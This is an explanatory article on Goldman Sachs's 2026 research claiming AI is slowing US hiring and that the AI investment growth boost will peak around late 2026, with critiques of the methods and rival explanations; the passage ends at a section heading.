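# Goldman Sachs on AI, weaker hiring and the peak of the AI investment boost (October 2026)

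## What Goldman Sachs said in October 2026

Goldman Sachs is a large American investment bank whose research division publishes economic forecasts for investors. In late October 2026, news reports attributed two claims about artificial intelligence (AI) to its economists. The first is that AI is weakening hiring in the United States, both inside and outside the technology industry, and most of all for younger workers. The second is that the economic boost from companies building AI infrastructure, mainly data centres and the chips inside them, will peak in late 2026 or early 2027. These claims come from several notes that different Goldman economists wrote between April and October, though some coverage presented them as a single new warning. The part about younger workers is among the oldest.

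### The note of 26 October

The main source is a client note by Jan Hatzius, Goldman's chief economist, titled "Global Views: Downside Growth Risks". *Global Views* is a recurring series, and AdvisorAnalyst's *Bending, Not Breaking* summarised the 11 May issue. The fullest public account of the October issue is *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a Fortune article that also covers a much gloomier note from another firm.

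Hatzius was writing about risks to growth in general, and AI was only one of them. Fuel prices had climbed back to around their spring highs because of fears of renewed fighting in the Middle East. Long-term interest rates had risen by about one percentage point across developed economies since early 2026. Hatzius thought this was partly because of government deficits and borrowing to pay for AI. If the rise in rates lasts, Goldman expects it to reduce GDP by a cumulative 0.6%.

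Hatzius wrote that AI investment is still rising rapidly but will rise more slowly, as a share of GDP, over the next year. Goldman therefore expected the "growth impulse" from this investment, meaning what the change in spending adds to economic growth, to peak in late 2026 or early 2027. It held this view even before investors began to worry about whether the boom could last. Goldman also expected the wealth effect, in which people spend more because their AI shares have gone up, to weaken. It estimated that this effect added 0.4 percentage points to US consumer spending growth over the past year.

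Hatzius was more guarded about jobs than the headlines suggested. He wrote that labour markets in developed economies still look solid overall, but that there are clearer signs that AI's effect is spreading beyond tech. The evidence is a correlation across industries rather than age groups. US non-manufacturing industries in which more firms use AI have weaker employment growth and higher unemployment.

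Hatzius's account of how AI investment will eventually pay for itself connects the two claims. Goldman's base case is that the investment will pay off through higher productivity and profits. One of the main ways this would happen is through disruption of the labour market, which hurts the economy in the short run. So the boost from construction and chip purchases could fade while the damage to hiring is still growing.

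A Goldman "memo" that circulated on social media at about the same time is almost certainly the Hatzius note, or a page from it. Wilkins (2026), in *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment*, described it as an apparently internal document linking AI to unemployment in finance, telecoms, technical services and administration, and mentioned it again in December in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026). The post Wilkins linked to is dated 26 October, the day the Hatzius note went out, and contains the same result. Goldman's other notes from those days were on different subjects. On 22 October Joseph Briggs, who co-leads the bank's global economics team, wrote about how many workers AI might displace and when. On 29 October Pierfrancesco Mei wrote about what happens to people who lose a job in an AI-exposed occupation, as Lichtenberg (2026)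 reported in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*.

### Where the headline's numbers come from

On 29 October, IBTimes UK published *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026), the version of the story with both claims in its headline. The article combined the Hatzius note with at least four earlier pieces of Goldman work, giving vague dates for some and no dates for others.

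The oldest figures, those on monthly jobs, come from a note by Goldman economist Elsie Peng, which Lichtenberg (2026) covered on 6 April in *AI is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month*. The bank published its own summary, *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026), later that month. The forecasts of hyperscalers' capital expenditure come from a note by Ryan Hammond dated 12 June, which 龙 (2026) reported on for a Chinese financial news site in *AI弹药远远还没耗尽*. Hyperscalers are the few very large companies that build and run most AI data centres, and capital expenditure is spending on lasting assets such as buildings and servers. The figure for the revenue those companies need to break even comes from a September note by Hammond's team, according to newmoney's *Goldman Sachs* (2026). The shortfall of 10,000 jobs comes from Briggs's note of 22 October, as both Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity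 payoff is real but narrow* (2026) and Infobae's *Goldman Sachs prevé que la IA desplace a uno de cada once* (2026) show.

| Figure in the IBTimes UK article | Original date | Goldman author | Where reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-exposed industries about 10,000 jobs below trend over three months | 22 October 2026 | Joseph Briggs | Human Resources Director; Infobae |
| Growth boost peaks in late 2026 or early 2027 | 26 October 2026 | Jan Hatzius | Lichtenberg |
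| Higher interest rates take 0.6% off GDP; share gains add 0.4 points to consumer spending growth | 26 October 2026 | Jan Hatzius | Lichtenberg |
| 25,000 jobs a month lost, 9,000 gained, 16,000 net | April 2026 | Elsie Peng | Lichtenberg; Goldman Sachs |
| Gap between entry-level and experienced workers up 0.6 points in unemployment, 1.3% in wages | Probably April 2026 | Probably Elsie Peng, who made the same comparison | Lichtenberg |
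| Hyperscaler spending growth slows from 84% to 22% (analysts' consensus) or to 45% (Goldman) in 2027 | 12 June 2026 | Ryan Hammond | 龙 |
| $300 billion of yearly AI revenue needed to break even | September 2026 | Ryan Hammond's team | newmoney |

Goldman had already revised some of these figures. By the end of May, it had cut the estimate of net job losses in its AI adoption tracker from 16,000 a month to about 11,000, mostly because data-centre construction was creating work (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy*). By September, Hammond's team had raised its forecast for growth in hyperscaler spending in 2027 from 45% to 54%.

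Press reports also disagree on what the 10,000 figure measures. IBTimes UK applied it to non-manufacturing industries, the group in Hatzius's comparison, whereas Briggs was measuring the industries most exposed to AI. Of the two accounts of Briggs's note, Human Resources Director describes a shortfall in employment and Infobae a shortfall in employment growth. A one-off gap of 10,000 would be negligible in a country with more than 150 million payroll jobs. If 10,000 is a monthly pace, it would add up to 120,000 over a year, which is small but not trivial. In either case, hiring to build AI facilities roughly offset it.

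The emphasis on younger workers comes from Peng's April note and from an August study of more than 800 occupations, in which Goldman found the strongest effects among people at the start of their careers, according to Financial Express' *300mn jobs exposed*. In an October note, Mei reported that among people who had already lost an AI-exposed job, those aged 35 and over had more trouble returning to full-time work. These findings are compatible because finding a first job and recovering from a layoff are different problems, but "younger workers are hit hardest" is a fair summary only of Goldman's work on finding a first job.

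### Jobs, unemployment and the slow hiring of 2025 and 2026

Most figures on US employment come from two monthly surveys. In one, the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks employers how many jobs they have on their payrolls. The change from month to month is payroll growth, the main official measure of hiring. This survey leaves out farm work and the self-employed, and it counts a person with two jobs twice. The unemployment rate comes from the other survey, which covers households. It is roughly the share of the labour force (people who have a job or are looking for one) who are out of work and have looked for a job in the past four weeks. A graduate who stops looking, or goes back to university to wait for a better job market, is no longer counted in the rate.

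The two measures can therefore diverge, and recently they have. US employers added only about 15,000 jobs a month in 2025 while the economy grew by 2.2%, according to Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* (2026). Peng's estimate of AI's net effect is about as large as that monthly gain, so even a small drag matters. Yet the unemployment rate was only 4.1% in July 2026, according to the official figure cited in Goldman Sachs' *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* (2026). Tighter immigration policy has slowed labour force growth, so the economy needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment steady.

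Employers have also been hiring few people and laying off few, a pattern economists call a low-hire, low-fire market. Fortune (2025) wrote of "job-hugging". According to Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026), Mei and a colleague, David Mericle, called the pattern "jobless growth" in October 2025 and expected it to last to some degree. New claims for unemployment benefit, a quick gauge of layoffs, had fallen to their lowest level of 2026 by early December, according to People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026). In a market like this, people with jobs mostly keep them, and weak demand hurts those looking for work.

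This is why "cutting jobs" is a poor description of what Hatzius found. An industry whose workforce growth slows from 2% to 1% a year has below-trend employment, but it still has more workers than before. IBTimes UK itself reported, further down its article, that some companies leave vacancies unfilled or hire fewer graduates instead of making mass layoffs. The association between AI use and weak employment also doesn't show which of the two, if either, is the cause. IBTimes UK's earlier *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026) had a similar problem. Its headline described AI displacing 9% of staff "globally", but the text gave Briggs's figure as 9% of US workers over a decade and pointed out that displacement means losing one's current position, not permanent unemployment.

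The second half of the October headline is accurate but easy to misread as a forecast that AI spending will soon fall. Economic growth is a change in output, so spending adds to growth only while it is rising, and adds less when it rises more slowly. In Hammond's September forecasts, for example, the five biggest spenders spend about $800 billion in 2026, a little over $1.2 trillion in 2027 and $1.4 trillion in 2028. Spending is highest in 2028, but it rises by less than $200 billion that year, compared with more than $400 billion in 2027. Goldman repeated on 11 November that it expects the total to keep climbing. CNA's *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026) reports the bank's forecast that annualised spending on AI hardware and intellectual property will rise from over $900 billion at the end of 2026 to $1.4 trillion a year later.

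### Exposure is not adoption

Many disagreements over AI and jobs begin with two measures that are easy to confuse, AI exposure and the AI adoption rate. AI exposure is a score for how much of the work in an occupation or industry AI could do or help with. When Goldman Sachs estimates that 300 million jobs worldwide are exposed to automation by AI, it is describing what the technology might do to the tasks in those jobs, whether or not anyone is using it there yet. The AI adoption rate is the share of businesses that report using AI. In the US it comes from a Census Bureau survey, and it had reached 23% of establishments by the time of Briggs's October note.

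Adoption figures depend heavily on what is asked and which firms answer. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively use AI. The Census figure that Goldman follows is a stricter measure because it covers only use in regular business functions.

The distinction bears directly on how new the October finding is. In an earlier analysis, from a time when 9.3% of US companies reported recent use of generative AI in production, Goldman Sachs found no significant correlation between AI exposure and job growth, unemployment or layoffs. Hatzius's result is for adoption. It is tempting to read the pair as before and after, with AI's effect emerging in between, and that may be right, but part of the difference could come from switching the yardstick. (Wilkins, describing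 the circulating memo, wrote of "exposure", where Lichtenberg's account of the note has the share of firms using AI.)

### Who Goldman's economists write for

Hatzius also heads Global Investment Research, the division where these economists work. They write primarily for the bank's clients, investors who want a view on growth, interest rates and share prices. That helps explain why the timing of a peak gets so much attention, because a slowdown in spending growth can move share prices well before spending itself falls.

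Goldman also has money at stake in the AI boom. Its wealth-management arm ends a September discussion with Hatzius by inviting readers to talk to its advisers about their AI investment strategy. Goldman Sachs Asset Management's *Investment Outlook 2026* presents AI as one of the forces shaping markets and offers to help investors seek returns from them. The bank's dealmakers advise companies that are deciding how to use AI, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported a survey in which more than 100 of them described what their clients were doing. According to Hammond's note in newmoney, the largest cloud companies now invest more than their operations bring in and have to borrow or issue shares to cover the difference. Investment banks earn money by arranging such deals.

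The bank has some safeguards. Analysts certify that the views they publish are their own, as Hatzius (2025) did in a presentation, and the wealth-management arm states that its material is not research. The bank's financial interest also doesn't favor every claim it makes. A firm that profits from AI investment gains little by telling clients that the boost to growth is about to fade. The influence of that interest on claims about jobs is harder to judge, because evidence that AI replaces workers is also evidence that AI is worth buying. The bank's interest gives the most reason for caution about its base case, that the investment will eventually pay off.

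### The main positions

Goldman takes a middle position. It thinks AI is already holding back hiring a little, that a recession could make this much worse, and that the investment will eventually prove worthwhile. Hatzius's best guess is that unemployment in ten years will be close to where it is now. Morgan Stanley, a rival bank, likewise found only a small effect on unemployment so far, according to Axios' *AI's impact on the job market is starting to show up* (2026). John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times puts more weight on other causes, pointing to the rise in interest rates in 2022. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists on the staff of the US central bank, judge the effects on the labour market to be small and mixed so far in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford see a much larger effect, but only on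 workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, spent much of 2025 warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, but has since softened that view. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expects net losses of less than 2 to 4% of jobs over five years and thinks the outcome depends on what companies choose to build. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, is the sharpest doubter about the investment. He wrote two days before Hatzius's note that AI had brought "zero financial payoff" to corporate America outside tech.

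## Goldman's case that AI is slowing hiring outside the technology industry

Goldman's estimates of AI's drag on US hiring in 2026 range from about 10,000 to 16,000 jobs a month, which is too small to see in the national totals given the size of forecast errors and revisions. Payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its September and October figures by a combined 78,000, as Lichtenberg reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Goldman's economists therefore look for the drag by comparing industries, occupations and countries where AI does a lot of work, or could, with those where it does little. Most of the results suggest that AI is slowing hiring.

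### Industries where more firms use AI

In Hatzius's October note, Goldman found that US non-manufacturing industries where more firms use AI in regular business functions tend to have slower employment growth and higher unemployment. Both correlations are statistically significant, which means that patterns this strong would rarely arise by chance if AI use were unrelated to employment.

Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs reported the same two correlations on 1 December in Goldman's AI Adoption Tracker, a regular note on the spread of AI and its effects. The two notes came out only five weeks apart, so they rest on mostly the same evidence.

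The comparison is possible because industries differ so much in how far they have taken up AI. By the December tracker 25.0% of US establishments were using it, but in computing and publishing the share was above 60%. Take-up is also running ahead of firms' own plans. In the tracker that Goldman published at the end of May, 19.5% of establishments used AI and 22.7% expected to be using it within six months, according to Lichtenberg. Firms have since overshot that forecast by 2.3 percentage points. If AI use does hold back hiring, this is a reason to expect the effect to grow. (The Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025 to cover AI use in any business function, so these readings are comparable with each other but not with older ones.)

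Leaving manufacturing out of such a test makes sense because including it would mix the jobs that come from building AI with the effect of using it. Factory employment has been rising again in 2026 amid strong orders from the AI infrastructure boom, as Richter noted in *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026), a breakdown of the November payroll figures by industry.

The sample still includes the tech industry. Software publishers and web portals count as non-manufacturing and use AI more than almost any other industry, so a few such extreme cases can change the slope for the whole sample. The correlation alone therefore doesn't show that AI's effect has reached other industries. The support for that claim is the list of industries, including finance and telecoms, in the memo that circulated in late October. A stricter test would exclude the tech industries and check whether the correlation remains.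 Press accounts of the two notes don't mention such a test. They also don't report the size of the slopes, which can be statistically significant but too small to matter much.

The order of events gives Goldman a better argument. In March 2025 Briggs and Dong found that job postings on Indeed had fallen in nearly all service industries, and that the decline was related to each industry's exposure to AI automation, as Fortune (2025) reported. That August, Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) still found no significant correlation between exposure and employment. By the end of May 2026 the tracker showed a slight positive correlation between an industry's AI use and unemployment among workers under 30. In October the correlations for the whole workforce were significant.

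A company that needs fewer people usually stops advertising vacancies first. Its headcount falls behind later, as people leave and are not replaced. So this is roughly the sequence one would expect if AI were responsible, even allowing for Goldman's switch from exposure to adoption. But one would expect the same sequence from any other slowdown that began in the same industries, so it supports Goldman's reading without proving it.

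### How Goldman arrived at 16,000 jobs a month

Elsie Peng's April estimate starts from occupations instead of industries. Peng needed a way to distinguish jobs where AI replaces people from jobs where it helps them, because the usual exposure scores combine the two.

Goldman already had a displacement score, which measures how easily AI could take over an occupation. When its economists assessed the risk of job loss in 2025, they considered how repetitive the tasks are, how serious an AI error would be, how the tasks connect to one another, and how valuable the AI-exposed tasks are compared with prevailing wages. They rated telemarketers among the occupations most at risk and air traffic controllers among the least. Peng combined a displacement score with an index of "complementarity" that economists at the International Monetary Fund developed. An occupation scores high on complementarity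 if AI can automate some of its tasks while others still need human judgment, creativity or dealings with people.

Goldman Sachs illustrates the difference with customer service representatives and interior designers. Both are exposed to AI, but designers do more unstructured work and have to visit the site more often, so AI is more likely to assist than replace them. In the resulting rankings, telephone operators face by far the highest risk of substitution, followed by insurance claims clerks and bill collectors, while education administrators and construction managers have the most to gain from augmentation, according to Financial Express' *Goldman Sachs warns AI could wipe out telephone operators*. People who work in the same office can fall on different lists, with legal assistants ranking high for substitution and lawyers for augmentation.

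To turn the scores into a number of jobs, Peng used a regression, a statistical method for estimating how one quantity varies with others. Such an estimate generally compares growth across occupations. Suppose that occupations with a high substitution score have been growing half a percentage point a year more slowly than otherwise similar occupations with a low one. A high-scoring occupation of one million people would then have 5,000 fewer jobs after a year than it would have had without AI. Adding up these gaps across all occupations gives a national total. Peng's totals were 25,000 fewer jobs a month through substitution and 9,000 more through augmentation, a net drag of about 16,000. As Lichtenberg pointed out, Goldman inferred these numbers from the regression and did not count jobs lost to AI.

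The 9,000 estimate is the less certain of the two. Peng acknowledged that economic theory doesn't predict whether augmentation will raise or lower hiring. When workers become more productive, employers can need fewer of them, but the output also gets cheaper, which can raise demand enough to increase hiring. Goldman's estimate implies that the second effect has been larger. Daron Acemoglu doubts that AI is augmenting workers much yet. He argued in a July Goldman Sachs podcast that current models aren't very good at complementing workers and that most people use them for small tasks such as checking text.

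Physicians and surgeons rank high for augmentation. By Richter's figures, health care and social assistance added 470,500 jobs in the year to November, surely mostly because people need care. Unless the regression allows for this, it could count hiring that would have happened anyway as an effect of AI. If so, the true net drag would be larger than 16,000.

Peng, by contrast, thought the real effect was probably smaller than 16,000, because the estimate doesn't fully capture hiring to build data centres or the extra demand for workers from higher productivity and incomes. Both omissions arise because a regression across occupations can only find differences between them. If AI made insurance cheaper and customers spent the savings in restaurants, insurers might employ fewer clerks and restaurants more waiters, leaving total employment the same. The regression would still find a gap between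 clerks and waiters, and the new restaurant jobs would widen it.

### How large 16,000 a month is

A drag of 16,000 jobs a month adds up to 192,000 over a year, or about 0.12% of the roughly 160 million jobs on US payrolls. Substitution alone, at 25,000 a month, would come to 300,000 jobs a year, or just under 0.2%.

Goldman also estimated that AI had raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points, which is consistent with its estimate of 192,000 missing jobs. The labour force is about 168 million people, according to AEI's *Goldman* (2025), a blog post from the American Enterprise Institute think tank. If every missing job left one more person unemployed, the rate would rise by 0.11 points. In practice some of those people would leave the labour force, but about 84,000 more unemployed people, fewer than half of the 192,000, would be enough for the increase to round to 0.1 points.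 This checks only Goldman's arithmetic, not whether AI was the cause.

Ordinary job turnover is far larger than Peng's drag of 192,000 jobs. Briggs said in the July podcast that the US economy creates around 30 million jobs a year and destroys 29 million. Peng's figure is about 0.6% of the jobs created. But employment growth is the difference between jobs created and jobs destroyed, and in 2025 that difference was only about the size of Peng's drag.

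### The estimates after April

Goldman has published several monthly figures in 2026, the first of which was a forecast. In February, Goldman strategist Lee Coppersmith expected AI-exposed industries to lose about 20,000 jobs a month during the year, with job creation elsewhere "potentially" making up for the losses, according to investingLive's *Goldman Sachs says AI is coming for the jobs market in 2026* (2026).

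| Date in 2026 | Goldman author | Figure | What it covers | Where reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Lee Coppersmith | 20,000 a month | Forecast of losses in AI-exposed industries, before any offset | investingLive |
| April | Elsie Peng | 16,000 a month | Occupations: substitution minus augmentation | Goldman Sachs |
| End of May | Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs | 11,000 a month | Net drag in AI-affected industries | Lichtenberg |
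| July | Joseph Briggs | 10,000 to 15,000 a month | Sectors where firms already use AI tools, combined | Goldman Sachs |
| October | Joseph Briggs | 10,000 over a three-month period | Gap from trend in the most AI-exposed industries | IBTimes UK |

These figures come from different methods. Peng ran a regression across occupations covering the whole economy. In July Briggs described a simpler method, which adds up the drag on job growth across sectors where companies have already developed and deployed AI tools, such as tech, management consulting and graphic design. The figures from May and October also refer to a group of affected industries, so they probably come from Briggs's method rather than Peng's.

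This casts doubt on the apparent improvement from 16,000 in April to 11,000 at the end of May. Lichtenberg's explanation is that data-centre construction was adding jobs, about 9,000 a month by then. That doesn't fit well, because subtracting 9,000 from 16,000 leaves 7,000 rather than 11,000, and construction isn't one of the white-collar industries where AI is displacing people. Goldman may have measured something different the second time, in which case the drop is no evidence that AI's effect became smaller.

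Press accounts do not make clear whether the October figure of 10,000 jobs is a one-off gap or a monthly pace, but Goldman's other findings make a monthly pace almost certain. In August the bank put employment in US call centres alone at 39% below trend. That industry employs hundreds of thousands of people, so the total gap must be many times larger than 10,000. Briggs's July estimate also supports a monthly pace, since a drag of 10,000 to 15,000 jobs a month would produce a gap of 10,000 within a single month.

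The phrase most likely means a drag of about 10,000 jobs a month, averaged over three months because monthly figures fluctuate. It could also mean 10,000 jobs in total across the three months, or about 3,300 a month, but that would be a steep drop from the same economist's July figure, and nobody reported one.

On this reading, the industry-based estimates have been nearly flat since the spring, at 11,000, then 10,000 to 15,000, then 10,000, all below the 20,000 that Coppersmith forecast. The share of establishments using AI rose from 19.5% in the May tracker to 23% in October. So far, more AI use hasn't brought a visibly larger monthly drag, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the effect is spreading. But the estimates are rough enough to miss a modest increase, and even a constant drag accumulates from month to month.

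### The August study of other countries

If AI is causing weak hiring in exposed US industries, similar industries in other rich countries should be struggling too. Goldman examined this in "Is AI Impacting Global Labor Markets?", published on 19 August 2026. The economists combined 11 surveys of AI use to compare adoption between countries. They then compared job openings across industries, measured employment in particular industries against its earlier trend, and related employment growth in more than 800 occupations to AI exposure.

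Job openings have grown more slowly since the second half of 2022 in industries more exposed to AI automation. This link is strongest in Germany, Australia and the US, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Finds Entry-Level Workers More Vulnerable to AI Displacement*. Goldman saw this as confirming its earlier finding on job postings, that companies in exposed industries may have rethought their hiring plans when generative AI arrived.

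The ranking of countries doesn't add to Goldman's case the way the ranking of industries does. If companies cut back on hiring because they were using AI, the relationship should be strongest where the most companies use it. City AM's *Goldman* lists the US, Britain, France and the Netherlands among the leading countries for AI adoption in the combined surveys. The US is on both lists, but Germany and Australia are not among the leading adopters that City AM named. The surveys may not be comparable enough to put much weight on this, and firms could have paused hiring in anticipation of AI before using it.

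Employment in call centres, software publishing, advertising services and management consulting has fallen sharply below trend. The gap is largest in call centres, where employment is 39% below trend in the US, 33% in Canada and 27% in Germany. Call centres are also the clearest example outside the technology industry, since AI systems can already answer customers' questions by phone or text. Goldman Sachs reported in March that Briggs had named uncertainty over tariffs and a sharp fall in immigration as causes of the wider slowdown in US hiring in the second half of 2025. Neither obviously explains why German call centres would need fewer people, but the comparison can't rule out another cause that many countries shared.

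### What "39% below trend" means

The 39% gap for call centres measures how far employment is below its earlier trend, not the share of workers lost. If an industry with 100 workers kept growing by 4% a year, it would have 117 after four years. If it actually has 90, it has shrunk by 10% but is 23% below trend. If it still has 100, it is about 15% below trend even though employment hasn't fallen. The faster an industry used to grow, the larger the gap when growth stops, and the more the result depends on the assumption that the old growth would have continued.

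Press accounts of the study give only the gap for call centres, not the number of jobs lost. Some of that 39% gap could be due to offshoring rather than AI, since moving work from the US to cheaper countries also lowers US employment.

Employment growth in the broader information and communication services industry has slowed in almost all major developed economies since 2022. Outside the US, however, employment is still close to its long-run trend or above it, according to Financial Express. Goldman called the US evidence the "most compelling", and official US figures show that the number of jobs has fallen. The "information" category, which includes software publishing, web portals, telecoms, film and broadcasting, had 2.74 million jobs in November 2026. That was 109,000 (almost 4%) fewer than a year earlier and about the same as in 2015.

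Richter attributes part of this decline to AI but also gives other reasons. Companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then corrected for it, and many workers moved to similar jobs at workplaces that the statistics put in a different industry. Employment in this category also fell for about a decade after the dotcom bust of 2000, long before generative AI. In 2025, Goldman's economists also accepted that overhiring explained some of the decline in tech's share of US employment, but they thought AI was probably involved too because the share had dropped below its steady pre-pandemic trend.

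### The result for all workers

In the occupation part of its August study, Goldman found that in the US, France and Canada, a 10% exposure to AI went with annual headcount growth about 0.1 percentage points lower for the workforce as a whole. An occupation in which AI could do half the work would thus grow about half a percentage point a year more slowly than one with no exposure. The effect on entry-level workers was larger.

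That slope is too gentle to explain why US call centres are 39% behind. Even an occupation with 100% exposure would grow only one point a year more slowly, which would leave it about 4% behind after four years. Either AI has little effect on most exposed occupations and a large effect on the few where the tools already work well, or call centres have other problems too. Goldman favours the first explanation. It wrote in the August study that the headwinds are visible where "labor-automating tools are already available". Briggs followed the same logic in July by adding up only the sectors with AI tools in use. Offshoring is a reason to think the second explanation is also partly true.

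The effect looks larger when the slope is applied to the whole country. Goldman estimates that AI could automate tasks accounting for 25% of all US work hours. If that figure measures the same kind of exposure, the August result would imply about 0.25 percentage points less job growth a year. With 160 million payroll jobs, that is 400,000 jobs a year, or about 33,000 a month, which is about twice Peng's net drag and more than the 25,000 a month from substitution alone.

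Goldman doesn't make this calculation, and the answer shouldn't be taken as a count of lost jobs, because the August result, like Peng's regression, compares occupations with one another. It therefore misses workers who find jobs in less exposed occupations and any extra demand that AI creates. But the exercise shows how uncertain the national total is under these methods, since reasonable assumptions can double it or make it much smaller. Goldman's claim that exposed occupations are growing more slowly than others is better supported than its estimate of the number of jobs this difference represents.

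The methods also share some weaknesses, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem. Both the April estimate and the August study depend on scores for what AI could do in each occupation. Office work that is easy to automate also tends to be easy to offshore, and many of the companies that employ clerks, consultants and advertising staff had just been through a hiring boom. Any problem that affects this kind of work in general will appear in both studies as an effect of AI. The October correlation is a useful addition because it uses firms' reports of their actual AI use. But the firms that use AI most may also be under the most pressure to cut costs, and that pressure could explain both their AI use and their weak hiring. Economists at the New York Federal Reserve, quoted in the Miami Herald, found that job vacancies in AI-exposed occupations began to fall behind before ChatGPT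 came out in late 2022.

### How far beyond tech the effect reaches

Goldman concluded in the August study that AI's effects "are limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". In July, Briggs called AI's effect a "fairly narrow labor market shock" without a big impact on the broader economy. In March, he had described management consultants, call-centre workers and graphic designers as relatively small parts of the job market. In its 2025 study, the bank estimated that about 2.5% of US jobs would be at risk if companies throughout the economy adopted the AI uses that existed then and cut staff in proportion to the efficiency gains.

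The list of affected industries has also changed less than the October headlines suggest. In August 2025 Goldman said job growth had weakened in marketing consulting, graphic design, office administration, call centres and several parts of tech. In December 2026 the tracker listed marketing, graphic design, customer service and some tech jobs. Goldman was therefore already reporting weakness outside tech more than a year before Hatzius wrote that the effect was spreading. The October material adds a significant correlation across industries and mentions finance and telecoms, both of which employ far more people than graphic design does.

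Broader job categories show little sign of trouble so far. Professional and business services, which has 22.59 million jobs, includes lawyers, accountants, consultants and office support staff as well as some tech workers. It added 197,000 jobs in the year to November, an increase of about 0.9%, after reaching a low point in October 2025. This is compatible with Goldman's findings, since a large industry can grow while parts of it shrink, and growth of 0.9% may still be below trend. But it does mean that AI's effect on white-collar work outside tech has so far been slower growth in some places, not a general decline.

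Goldman wrote in its outlook for 2027 that an "AI-driven layoff wave" had yet to appear, according to Cameron in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*. The bank expects a slightly weaker version of the low-hire, low-fire market to last through 2027, still at what it considers full employment. It expects displacement by AI to have a larger impact only after that.

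## The case that other causes explain most of the weak hiring

Even on Goldman's figures, AI explains only a small part of the slowdown in US hiring. Employers added an average of 166,000 jobs a month in 2023 and 2024 but only 9,700 a month in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026). If AI had reduced job growth by 16,000 a month throughout 2025, as in Goldman's April estimate, it would account for about a tenth of that drop. Hiring picked up in 2026 while AI use kept spreading. Employers added an average of 86,000 jobs a month through October, or about 78,000 if that average doesn't include the latest revisions.

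Sceptics can therefore accept that AI has some effect. They argue that tariffs, lower immigration and other ordinary forces explain the weak national hiring totals, and this is hard to dispute. Some also argue that ordinary forces explain why jobs exposed to AI have done worse than other jobs. This second claim matters more because Goldman's case depends on comparing those two groups of jobs.

### The Federal Reserve staff paper and the Yale tracking

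Carollo and colleagues published their paper on 12 November 2026 but had finished most of the analysis in June, before Goldman's August study of other countries and its October result. On jobs, they review existing research and judge the effects so far "small and somewhat mixed", with some evidence of an effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations. They think most of the transition is still to come. This is close to Goldman's own view. The paper is useful as an outside assessment of the research up to mid-2026, but it doesn't test Goldman's later findings.

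The best-known study of the national totals comes from the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre. The researchers tracked the share of workers in each occupation for 33 months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of people in the most vulnerable occupations should have fallen, but the researchers found broad stability. Fortune's *The Gen Z hiring nightmare is real* (2025) reports that the mix of occupations had shifted slightly, but within historical norms. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab, named a slowing economy, an ageing population and lower immigration as the biggest forces on the labour market, "not AI".

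Clubic's *L'IA n'a pas détruit le marché du travail*, a French report from June 2026, still relied on the 33-month analysis, which ends in August 2025. It also reported that the Yale team found no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment.

The Yale result is good evidence against claims of mass displacement but almost no evidence against Goldman's estimate, because the Yale method can't rule out an effect that small. If AI had reduced employment by 16,000 jobs a month from ChatGPT's release, the total after 33 months would be 528,000, or about 0.3% of US payroll jobs. Ordinary changes in the occupational mix would easily hide a loss of that size.

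### Tariffs and lower immigration

Tariffs can slow hiring even before they raise costs. A company that doesn't know what its imports will cost next year has a reason to delay hiring, because it can fill a vacancy later but can't easily undo a hire. The timing of the tariffs fits the national slowdown well, and Briggs named tariff uncertainty as one of the two shocks behind it. Factories, which are especially exposed to trade, cut 113,000 jobs in 2025. They added 101,000 in the first ten months of 2026, partly because of orders from the AI boom. But tariffs are a poor explanation for weak hiring in call centres and graphic design, which import very little.

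Lower immigration, the other shock Briggs named, and the retirement of baby boomers both reduce the supply of workers. Some economists now think the economy needs almost no new jobs each month to keep unemployment steady. In the speech *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) noted that job creation and labour force growth had both been near zero over the past year. *Goldman economists on the Gen Z hiring nightmare* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported a similar point from Goldman's Mei and Mericle in October 2025, who expected new workers to contribute only modestly to growth because of ageing and lower immigration.

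A shortage of workers and a shortage of jobs both lead to low payroll growth, but they should have opposite effects on wages. If employers were mainly short of workers, they would be bidding up pay. But hourly pay rose by only 3% in the year to November 2026, the weakest gain in nearly six years, which suggests that demand for workers is weak too.

Despite weak hiring, the unemployment rate fell from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% a year later, according to IndustryWeek's *November Jobs Report* (2026). IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November* reports that the labour force shrank by about 1.04 million people over the same period. The number of unemployed people fell by only about 0.8 million, so slightly fewer people were working. Unemployment fell because people left the labour force. Lower immigration helps explain that, but it can't explain why graduates struggle to find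 office jobs, since having fewer competitors should have made their search easier.

### Higher interest rates

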